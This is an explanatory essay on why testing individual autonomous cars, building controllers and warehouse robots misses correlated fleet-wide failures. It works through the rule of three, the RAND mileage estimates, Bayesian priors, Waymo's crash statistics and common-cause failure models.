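# Correlated failures in fleets of connected autonomous machines, and why testing misses them

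## Connected fleets and how their safety is tested

Engineers might try out a new control system on a few hundred cars and find that it passes every test. Manufacturers could then install it in millions of cars, and one day it could brake all of them at the same moment.

The engineers may not have been careless. Each trial car could have driven safely for thousands of hours, and the engineers could have read the results correctly, because the tests covered cars one at a time. The braking happened across a fleet, which is a group of many machines of the same kind running the same or nearly the same software. Failures are correlated when several machines fail together more often than they would by independent chance. Cars are the familiar example, but the same problem arises in buildings where networked controllers run the heating and cooling, and in warehouses where many robots share one floor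 and one server.

All these machines are autonomous to some degree. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) drew on 45 publications, a focus group of eight people and interviews with five practitioners, and found no universal definition of the term. The shared idea was a system that performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. Some interviewees wanted to keep the term for systems that learn, while others accepted systems that follow fixed rules. The looser usage is better for studying joint failure, because a simple rule copied into a million devices can make them act in unison as easily as a neural network can.

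### What connects the machines

A driverless taxi has cameras and other sensors, and its computer plans a path and steers along it. A building control system takes in temperatures, occupancy and perhaps the price of electricity, and switches fans, chillers and heat pumps on and off. A warehouse robot carries shelves or bins to the people who pack orders, usually along a route assigned by a central server.

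Software is the most obvious connection between machines of the same model. The manufacturer copies one program to all of them, so any mistake in the program is in every machine. In June 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market for driverless taxis, had to recall almost its whole fleet over one kind of error. The recall followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Only some of the cars had done this, but the others ran the same driving software.

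The software also changes after the sale, through over-the-air updates sent by network, often to a whole fleet within days. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company began sending "FSD v14 lite", a version of its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance package, to cars with its older AI3 computer. Its engineers had distilled the driving behavior of the version for the newer AI4 computer into a build that the older cameras and processor could run. Cars with different hardware can therefore share much of their driving behavior, and counting hardware models may make a fleet look more varied than it is.

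Connected machines may also share maps and cloud services. Cars download maps and notices of closed roads. A building controller may fetch weather forecasts, prices and its daily schedule from the vendor's servers, and many warehouse robots stand still without instructions from their servers. Bad data from a common source reaches every machine that relies on it. Song and colleagues mention a man who made Google Maps show a traffic jam by putting 99 mobile phones in a child's cart. He did not have to tamper with anyone's phone or car, and every driver who checked that street on the map saw the same false jam.

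Driverless cars also depend on remote assistance staff, who advise a vehicle over the network when its software is unsure what to do, for instance whether it may pass a truck that blocks the lane. The car normally keeps driving itself, and the worker only answers the question. One worker can look after many cars this way if few of them need help at once. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) names teleoperators, who do this work, among the things Waymo needs to grow. A car that cannot continue its trip enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop.

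The last connection is physical and needs no network. A car that brakes forces the driver behind to brake. Buildings that start their chillers in the same minute draw on the same electricity grid, and a stalled robot blocks an aisle that other robots use. Cars from two companies can meet on the same road even if the companies write their software separately, rent different servers and hire different staff.

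### How large the fleets are

Waymo's driverless taxi fleet had about 4,000 vehicles on October 19, 2026. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, and Stumpf gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Hubbard (2026) cites state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day.

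The Chinese company Pony.ai (小马智行) had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide, also Chinese, had more than 2,300 robotaxis on October 31, out of about 4,100 automated vehicles in total (东方财富网, *Robotaxi双子星三季报*, 2026). Together with Waymo, the two companies had roughly 9,000 robotaxis in the autumn of 2026. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), Baidu's Apollo Go, another large service, had reached 30 cities by October, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometers autonomously in the third quarter.

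Millions of privately owned cars have updatable driver assistance. Tesla alone had delivered more than 10 million cars by the autumn of 2026, and 1.74 million customers had active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. That count includes people who paid once for the package and excludes free trials. Tesla reported 1.48 million at the end of June, so it added about 260,000 users in three months, about 65 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet.

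Some of the 10 million cars delivered have been scrapped, and the rest do not all run the same software version. One bad update could affect more cars than the number with subscriptions, since Teslas without the package also receive updates and have automatic emergency braking. The largest difference between these cars and a robotaxi is the person in the driver's seat. Tesla states that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver who is quick enough can press the accelerator when the car slows for no reason. So the millions of cars in the thought experiment already exist, but nearly all of them have someone at the wheel. There are still far fewer driverless cars, though Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold in about 14 months.

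### The usual sequence of tests

Developers usually test connected autonomous machines on the bench first, then in simulation, on a closed track, in road trials and finally in monitored service, though the stages overlap and companies divide them differently. In 2021 Song and colleagues listed the lack of settled standards or guidelines among the main obstacles to testing autonomous systems, along with unpredictable surroundings, complexity and access to data.

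Engineers doing bench tests first run pieces of the program one by one. They then load the whole program onto the real control computer while a second computer feeds it recorded or simulated sensor signals. A building controller, for example, can spend weeks connected to a simulated boiler. Bench tests catch many ordinary programming errors, but they are weaker on components trained on data, because how these components behave depends on what they have learned and what they encounter in use. Song and colleagues call unit tests, component tests and code review inadequate for these systems.

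Simulation puts the software into a virtual street, building or warehouse. Its great advantage is that testers can safely repeat a dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, ten thousand times at slightly different speeds. Some companies also train their software in simulation. 小马智行 describes how Pony.ai improves its driving software in simulated traffic by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The problems a simulator can reveal depend on what its builders put into it, and Song and colleagues report that keeping simulated environments in line with the real world remains difficult.

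On a closed track, engineers test a real car with dummy pedestrians, staged lane changes and wet surfaces. The tires, brakes and sensors behave as they would on a public road, but the encounters are planned. Warehouse robots get a similar test in a hall with a handful of machines. Building controllers usually go into one or two pilot buildings, which is closer to a road trial.

Road trials move testing to public streets, where companies remove safeguards a few at a time. At first an employee sits behind the wheel, and later nobody does. The first riders are staff or guests. In 2026, Pony.ai was running road tests in Manchester. In Zagreb it had opened a ride service in April and in September began fully driverless trips for invited passengers, according to 小马智行. Baidu was testing on open roads in London and without drivers on Hong Kong's airport island, as 杨 reported. Tesla moved faster with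 the Cybercab, a car it designed as a taxi. Its engineers began driving production Cybercabs on public roads in the second quarter, employees took rides on the company's Texas campus in July, and the car entered the taxi service in Austin on September 3, according to Tesla and 苏. This speed is less surprising given that Tesla had been developing its driving software in other models for years.

In monitored service, the public rides in the cars while the company records faults, near misses and requests for help. This is a stage of testing too, because the cars still encounter situations that did not arise in any earlier stage. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities and that they kept running into unexpected situations they had no script for.

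Through most of this sequence, engineers watch one machine or a few. Simulations often surround the software under test with simple scripted vehicles, and much more rarely with hundreds of copies of itself. A test track holds a handful of cars. A road trial may involve hundreds, but the company spreads them over several cities and judges each car by its own behavior. The full fleet runs the same version over the same network at the same hour only once it is in service, so a joint failure discovered then has already affected the public. Updates make joint failures even harder to catch in testing. A car that completed the whole sequence in March may be running different software by June, and a company that updates every few weeks cannot put each version through every stage at full length.

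### Failure, independence and common cause

A machine fails when it does not do what its task requires, or does something the task forbids. A driverless car can therefore fail without crashing. If it stops in its lane because it cannot continue, it has failed to provide transport, even if stopping was the safest option left. One stopped car is a nuisance, but many stopping at once can close roads, as in Wuhan in March 2026 and San Francisco in December 2025. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the Wuhan cars stalled in traffic after what police called a suspected system failure. In San Francisco, Waymo cars stood still during a power cut.

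The per-machine failure rate is the number of failures in the fleet divided by the fleet's total hours or miles of use. Engineers call the total hours vehicle-hours. If 400 cars drive for 1,000 hours each, they accumulate 400,000 vehicle-hours, and four failures in that time give a rate of one per 100,000 vehicle-hours. The rate is the same whether the four cars failed in different months or in the same minute.

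Two failures are independent if learning about one tells you nothing about how likely the other is. In that case the probability of both is the product of the two:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that each of two cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both cars fail on the same day is 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose instead that the cars fail only when a network they both depend on goes down, which happens on one day in 1,000. Each car is as reliable as before, but both fail on the same day 1,000 times as often.

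The network outage in this example is a common cause, which is a single event or defect that makes several machines fail. A faulty update is another. When the failures spread far enough to disable the larger system that relies on the machines, such as a city's roads or a regional grid, the danger is a systemic risk. Common causes account for much correlated failure but not for all of it, because one machine's failure can also bring about the next. There are four ways in which failures in a fleet become linked:

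1. Many machines contain the same defect, and one condition triggers it in all of them.
2. Many machines depend on the same service, such as a network, a cloud server or a remote staff, and lose it together.
3. Many machines respond in the same way to the same signal, so that each works as its designers intended and the sum of their actions does the damage.
4. The machines interact, and what one of them does worsens the conditions for the next, as when a light touch on the brakes grows into a standstill further back in the line.

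Engineers testing a single car on a track may find the defect from the first item if they happen to create the condition that triggers it. But the test cannot show how many cars on the road would meet that condition in the same minute. The other three links exist only where there are many machines, or a service supporting many machines. Since most tests use single machines or small groups, the question is what they can establish about joint failure.

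## What failure-free testing shows about a single machine

A machine may get through a test without failing partly because of luck. Suppose engineers run a car for 1,000 hours and nothing goes wrong. The car may be nearly perfect, or it may fail once every 2,000 hours on average and have been lucky this time. The longer it runs without failing, the less plausible luck becomes as an explanation.

### The rule of three

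Let r be the per-machine failure rate, in failures per vehicle-hour, and let T be the length of the test in vehicle-hours. Divide the test into a large number n of short, equal slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through it is 1 − rT/n. If failures in different slices are independent, these chances multiply, and the chance of a clean test is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

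P(no failure in T hours) = exp(−rT)

where exp(−rT) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rT. The car that fails once every 2,000 hours has a 61% chance of a clean 1,000 hours.

Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, which here means ruling out every failure rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, or roughly

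r < 3/T

A failure-free test of 400,000 vehicle-hours therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below one failure per 133,000 vehicle-hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. The 95% means that a car with a rate above this limit would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such tests. The probability that this car's rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

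Engineers often aim for at most one failure per billion hours in the most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite this limit for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. They calculate that if a critical system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion failure-free vehicle-hours, which a test fleet of 400 cars running day and night would need more than 850 years to accumulate. The target is reasonable for cars too, because 10 million cars that each drove an hour a day would still have a failure about every 100 days.

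Deaths on American roads are much more frequent than that. In 2013 there were 1.09 per 100 million miles, which at an average of 25 miles per hour is one death per 3.7 million vehicle-hours. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average human driver was that year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4, with 1.34 in 2022. At the higher 2022 rate, 224 million miles would be enough.

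### The RAND mileages

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organization RAND. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. That was too little driving to compare the fleet's injuries or deaths with those of human drivers, so Kalra and Paddock asked how much would be enough. To turn miles into years, they imagined 100 test cars, more than any company was known to have, driving around the clock all year at 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year.

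| What the driving must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test without failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
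| The rate is better than human drivers', if it is truly 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Testing takes far more miles if the cars are allowed to fail, because there must be enough failures to estimate the rate reliably. If x deaths occur, chance can move the estimated rate up or down by about 1.96/√x of its value. Reducing this error to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A safer car would need more miles because deaths would be less frequent.

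The test in the last row has to distinguish between two rates that are close together, 1.09 and 0.872. Driving 11 billion miles gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and driving 5 billion gives a 50% chance. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, the test would require 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock kept these figures as low as they reasonably could. For example, they treated the human death rate as exact and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot show before release that a car causes few enough deaths and injuries, and they urged developers to add other methods, such as simulation and scenario-based testing.

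Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers in which Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He asked why the calculation assumed only 100 cars when Tesla sells more than a million a year. If 100,000 cars drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper on airliners and other critical systems, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all. Aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had few accidents, but it is hard to judge at certification whether a new type will be one of the bad ones.

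Strigini is right about approval, because by the time 100,000 cars are on the road, the public already bears the risk that the test was supposed to measure. But Jones's arithmetic describes how a company can learn its failure rate after release, and most current knowledge of driverless crash rates comes from cars in paid service.

### Why the testing problem is older than driverless cars

Computer scientists had reached the same limit with aircraft and industrial software more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail.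 Testing 10 copies at once would cut the average wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to about 114 years. A single failure would then give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers can fit a curve to a program's improvement as bugs are removed and predict when it will be reliable enough, but the predicted time can be impractically long. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs and found that, even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent errors get fixed first, which leaves the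 rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the machine runs all three versions and follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, its chance of failing in any given hour could be as high as 1%.

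Testing also cannot establish that different versions of a program fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably turn up no joint failure, and engineers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the versions were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions were independent. They could see this only because their programs failed fairly often. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that errors coincide because some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even programmers who have never met tend to make mistakes in the same places.

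Their own calculation was Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis begins with a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, called the prior, and uses the test results to revise it. For an observer who begins with no view about the failure rate, they found that after t₀ clean hours the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Engineers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a billion more. If they can test for only 1,000 hours and want a median time to failure of a million hours, they must more or less believe the machine meets that target before they start testing.

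Such a belief would need evidence. A company might point to its earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that n successes in n similar projects give the next one only an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes in ten projects would justify a probability of about 92%, and even that assumes the new project resembles the old ones.

### How prior evidence changes the mileage

Companies have some grounds for thinking a car is safe before they put it on the road, but RAND's method does not take those grounds into account. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) try to count this earlier evidence without making the result too optimistic. The assessor can state a single belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, instead of assigning a probability to every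 possible failure rate. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable answer.

For a test without deaths, the least favorable prior puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and the other 10% on a car only just worse than they are, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. The odds in favor of the safe car then start at 9:1, and 95% confidence requires 19:1. Raising the odds by that factor of about 2.1 takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

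So the saving depends on being 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, since engineers can verify such a system by established methods. Failure-free simulated driving would add to it. They would also consider what share of earlier systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. Driverless cars have a short history, and an assessor who acknowledges this may end up closer to the weaker prior.

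Once people have died, the method also requires far more miles than the classical calculation. Suppose a company wants to show a death rate 20% below the human one, and there have been 43 deaths. With the strong prior, it would need 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under the classical calculation.

### What service data now show

RAND's table implied that injury and crash rates would become measurable after a few million to a few hundred million miles, and they have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes the peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo's researchers. Over the first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A later paper on 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. It also found 85% fewer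 crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The paper puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025.

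Six months later the total was 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. For crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. That is about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number and could be low by chance, but even if the true average were nine, the reduction would be about 85%.

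Waymo chose the benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit. Companies must report even trivial scrapes by driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, by this standard, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin,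 where the sample was small.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta because its cars had none there. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles in the area. By the rule of three, that record supports a rate below 0.35 per million miles, and the human rate is 0.22, so the cars could still be worse than human drivers. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious-injury crash support a rate below 0.045, well under the human rate of 0.15.

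The death rate remains uncertain. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and gives no separate rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports they studied, but at the national average, about 50 million miles of driving would lead to only half a death, and 271 million miles would lead to three or four. Even if nobody had died in those 271 million miles, they would fall just short of the 275 million that RAND's easiest test for deaths requires. A single death would raise the 3 in the rule of three to 4.7 and the requirement to about 435 million miles.

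The safer the cars are, the sooner their record can show it. If they prevent 80% of deaths, around 600 million miles would probably be enough, and Waymo could reach that total within two years at its pace in the first half of 2026. If they prevent only 20%, showing it would take RAND's 11 billion miles, which is more than 50 years of driving at the same pace. The national average is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets, and Waymo advises against using it.

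Much less is certain about other companies. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### Three assumptions behind every figure

All these calculations assume that the software doesn't change during the test, but Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles over several years of revisions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that running the repaired program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Chambers goes further, arguing that every changed line of code invalidates claims based on safe operating hours.

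That is too strict, because a new version usually has much in common with the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence carries over. Under the strong prior, a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death has just met the requirement. If the engineers are certain that an update makes it no more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. Waymo's whole fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, engineers who were 99% sure about an update would need more than a month of driving by the whole fleet, and many updates arrive sooner than that.

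The calculations also assume that test conditions match those of later use. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive most, but not for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. A company that moves to a snowy city faces the same calculation as one that installs a new version, and has less reason to be 99% sure.

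The remaining assumption is independence, which most authors leave implicit but Koopman and Wagner state explicitly in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016). As a benchmark, they used New York's 13,437 licensed taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive 401 million miles without such a crash, provided that the tests are representative and that faults are "random independent". Koopman and Wagner called even this distance optimistic.

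Lapses by human taxi drivers are roughly independent, since one driver's lapse does not cause thousands of others in the same minute. Driverless cars that run the same program can all fail on the same trigger, so their driving hours do not count as separate trials.

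## Correlated failure, and why more test hours do not measure it

A company can know its per-machine failure rate exactly and still not know whether its cars will fail one at a time or all at once. The case against relying on test hours starts from this gap and has four premises:

1. The per-machine failure rate fixes how many failures to expect in the long run, but not how they cluster.
2. The more the failures cluster, the likelier a test of a given size is to end without any.
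3. When a cause strikes every car at once, adding cars to the test adds no information about how often it strikes. Only calendar time does.
4. The worst fleet-wide failures are too rare to show up in the time that companies can spend on testing.

If all of this is true, no affordable amount of test driving can show that a fleet is safe from failing all at once. The statements about clustering are arithmetic, but whether a cause affects every car and whether it is rare are factual questions whose answers differ by cause.

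### What correlation means

Let q be the probability that any one car fails in a given hour. The failures of two cars, A and B, are correlated if

P(A and B) > q²

and the usual measure of how strongly is the correlation coefficient

c = (P(A and B) − q²) / (q − q²)

The correlation c between the failures of cars A and B is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if neither ever fails without the other. When failures are rare, c is roughly the probability that B fails in an hour in which A fails. If each car fails once in a million hours, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one car fails, the other is about 10,000 times as likely as usual to fail in the same hour.

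The choice of an hour as the window affects which failures are counted together. Two cars that get stuck in the same snowstorm, one at eight and the other at eleven, fail in different hours but on the same day. Engineers have to choose a window that suits the damage they worry about, such as seconds for cars braking on a highway and perhaps a day for heating systems in winter.

In their Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen note that engineers have analyzed common-cause failures for almost five decades without agreeing on a definition. The strictest definition in the slides, from 1980, excludes failures that spread from one machine to the next. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, such as a programming error, and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes many machines to it.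 Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, maintenance staff and location.

### One failure rate, two fleets

A company might run a million driverless cars day and night, with each car failing once per million hours on average. If the failures are independent, the fleet will average about one failure per hour. Some hours will have two or three, but an hour with ten or more will occur only about once in 1,000 years.

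Now suppose that every failure comes from a single cause that stops all the cars together. Each car still fails once per million hours, so the cause must occur once per million hours, or about once every 114 years. When it does, the company's million cars all stop at once. The long-run average is still one failure an hour.

Banks have the same problem with loans, which tend to default together in a recession. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, give the general formulas. Among n borrowers, or n cars, the average number of failures and its variance are

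average = nq

variance = nq(1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1)c)

The correlation does not affect the average, but it can account for most of the variance. For the million cars, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is one car an hour if c = 0 and 1,000 cars an hour if c = 1.

The second fleet is more dangerous, even though both have the same number of failures in the long run, because failures do more harm when they happen together. A towing company can routinely handle one stopped car an hour, but a million cars stopped at once would block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need. The developer also loses the chance to learn from one failure before the rest occur. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that developers may count on small losses between a defect's first activation and its repair. Independent failures allow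 this because the first one involves a single car, but with a common cause the first failure already involves the whole fleet.

Before selling the million cars, the company runs 100 of them for a year, a total of 876,600 vehicle-hours. The expected number of failures is 0.88 in either kind of fleet, but this average comes from a moderate chance of one or two failures in the independent fleet and a 0.9% chance that all 100 cars fail in the common-cause fleet.

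| | Independent failures | One cause that stops every car |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each car | once per million hours | once per million hours |
| Failures in the full fleet | about one car an hour | a million cars once in 114 years |
| Expected failures in the trial | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance of a clean trial | 42% | 99% |
| Chance of a clean first year with all million cars | practically zero | 99% |

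The more dangerous fleet is therefore much more likely to pass. Regulators who approved only designs with clean trials would reject most independent fleets and approve nearly all common-cause fleets.

The first year on sale would make the company even more confident. A million cars running for a year accumulate almost 8.8 billion vehicle-hours. If none fails, which has a 99% probability in the common-cause fleet, the 3/T rule appears to support a rate below one failure per 2.9 billion hours. That would beat the airliner target of one per billion hours, but the true rate is almost 3,000 times higher than the calculated limit. The formula is correct, but the engineers have counted each vehicle-hour as a separate trial when they observed only one year.

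Zhao and colleagues also treat each mile as independent of every other. They acknowledge that this may not hold, but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical scenarios. It probably is acceptable for the crashes they had in mind, in which one car misjudges one situation. But an estimate of joint failure can't use it, because assuming independence means assuming that joint failures happen only by coincidence.

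### The sample is calendar time

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet-wide cause of failure occurs less than once per million hours, engineers need about 3 million calendar hours without it, or about 342 years. Testing 10,000 cars instead of 100 does not shorten the wait, because the cars all run during the same hours and adding more does not add hours in which the cause could occur.

Koopman, Kane and Black list several events that can affect many cars at once, including leap seconds, the change to daylight saving time, extreme weather, coordinated attacks on a security flaw, and pedestrians in costume at Halloween or Mardi Gras. A year-long trial includes one Halloween, whether the company tests 100 cars or 100,000. A trial from April to September misses Halloween, the autumn clock change and the first snow. Leap seconds are rarer. There were none from 2017 to 2025, so engineers could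 have tested a fleet for those nine years without learning how its software handles them.

If the suspected cause is a defect in the driving software, the count of failure-free days restarts with every new version. By the same rule, two months without a fleet-wide failure supports only the claim that the version fails less than about once every 20 days. A mobile network or power grid changes more slowly, so outage records from before an update remain relevant.

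### Models for the cases in between

Real fleets have failures of both kinds. The standard models for combining them come from reliability engineering, which usually deals with redundant parts inside one machine or plant. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the idea within a single vehicle, where a backup protects less than its designers expect if the same influence impairs it and the part it backs up. Sensors that work on different principles reduce this overlap but cannot always remove it, so analysts have to model the dependence.

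The most widely used model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each machine into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the share of a machine's failures that come from common causes, and the model assumes that each of these makes the whole group fail. If β is 5% in the million-car fleet, an average of 0.95 cars an hour fail on their own, and the whole fleet fails once in 20 million hours, or about 2,300 years. The trial of 100 cars then has a 43% chance of recording no failures, compared with 42% if all failures are independent, which is too small a difference for the trial to measure β.

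The interval of 2,300 years depends on what counts as a failure. If each car gets stuck and needs rescue once per 1,000 hours instead of once per million hours, the same β of 5% means that all million cars would be stuck together every 2.3 years.

Engineers usually get β from a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. Its 37 questions cover topics such as physical separation and staff training, and the answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist, from 1987, allows values from 0.1% to 30%. Critics say some questions in IEC 61508 are ambiguous and the scores are unexplained and seem a bit arbitrary.

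There is little reason to apply these values to cars, because the checklists are for small groups of redundant devices and a fleet may have a million copies of one program. Whether a software defect causes joint failures depends mainly on its trigger. If the trigger is a date, all the cars reach it together, and nearly all the failures from that defect are joint. But if the trigger is a mattress lying in the road at dusk, the cars encounter it one at a time, and the same kind of programming error produces nearly independent failures.

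A common cause often disables only some of the machines. The binomial failure rate model, from 1977, allows for this. Shocks arrive at a rate ν, and each machine fails in a shock with probability p. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, a safety system has three redundant channels and fails only if all three do. Each channel fails on its own five times per million hours. Shocks arrive ten times per million hours and disable each channel with a probability of 20%, which adds two failures per channel per million hours. Shocks therefore cause 29% of each channel's failures. But if engineers inspect the system once a year, shocks account for 94% of the probability that it is down when someone needs it, because independent failures rarely overlap in all three channels.

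Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin had published a more general model in 1967. It gives every possible group of machines its own shock, which arrives at its own rate and disables exactly that group. With two cars there are three shocks: one disables only A, one only B and one both. If their rates are a, b and s, car A fails at the rate a + s and car B at the rate b + s. The chance that both get through a test of t hours is

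exp(−(a + b + s)t)

If the cars failed independently at the same individual rates, the probability of a clean test would be exp(−(a + b + 2s)t), which is smaller. This is because a shared shock gives the test one chance to fail, while independent failures at the same rates give it two. For any number of test cars, if some shocks hit two or more of them, a clean result is more likely than it would be with independent failures at the same individual rates.

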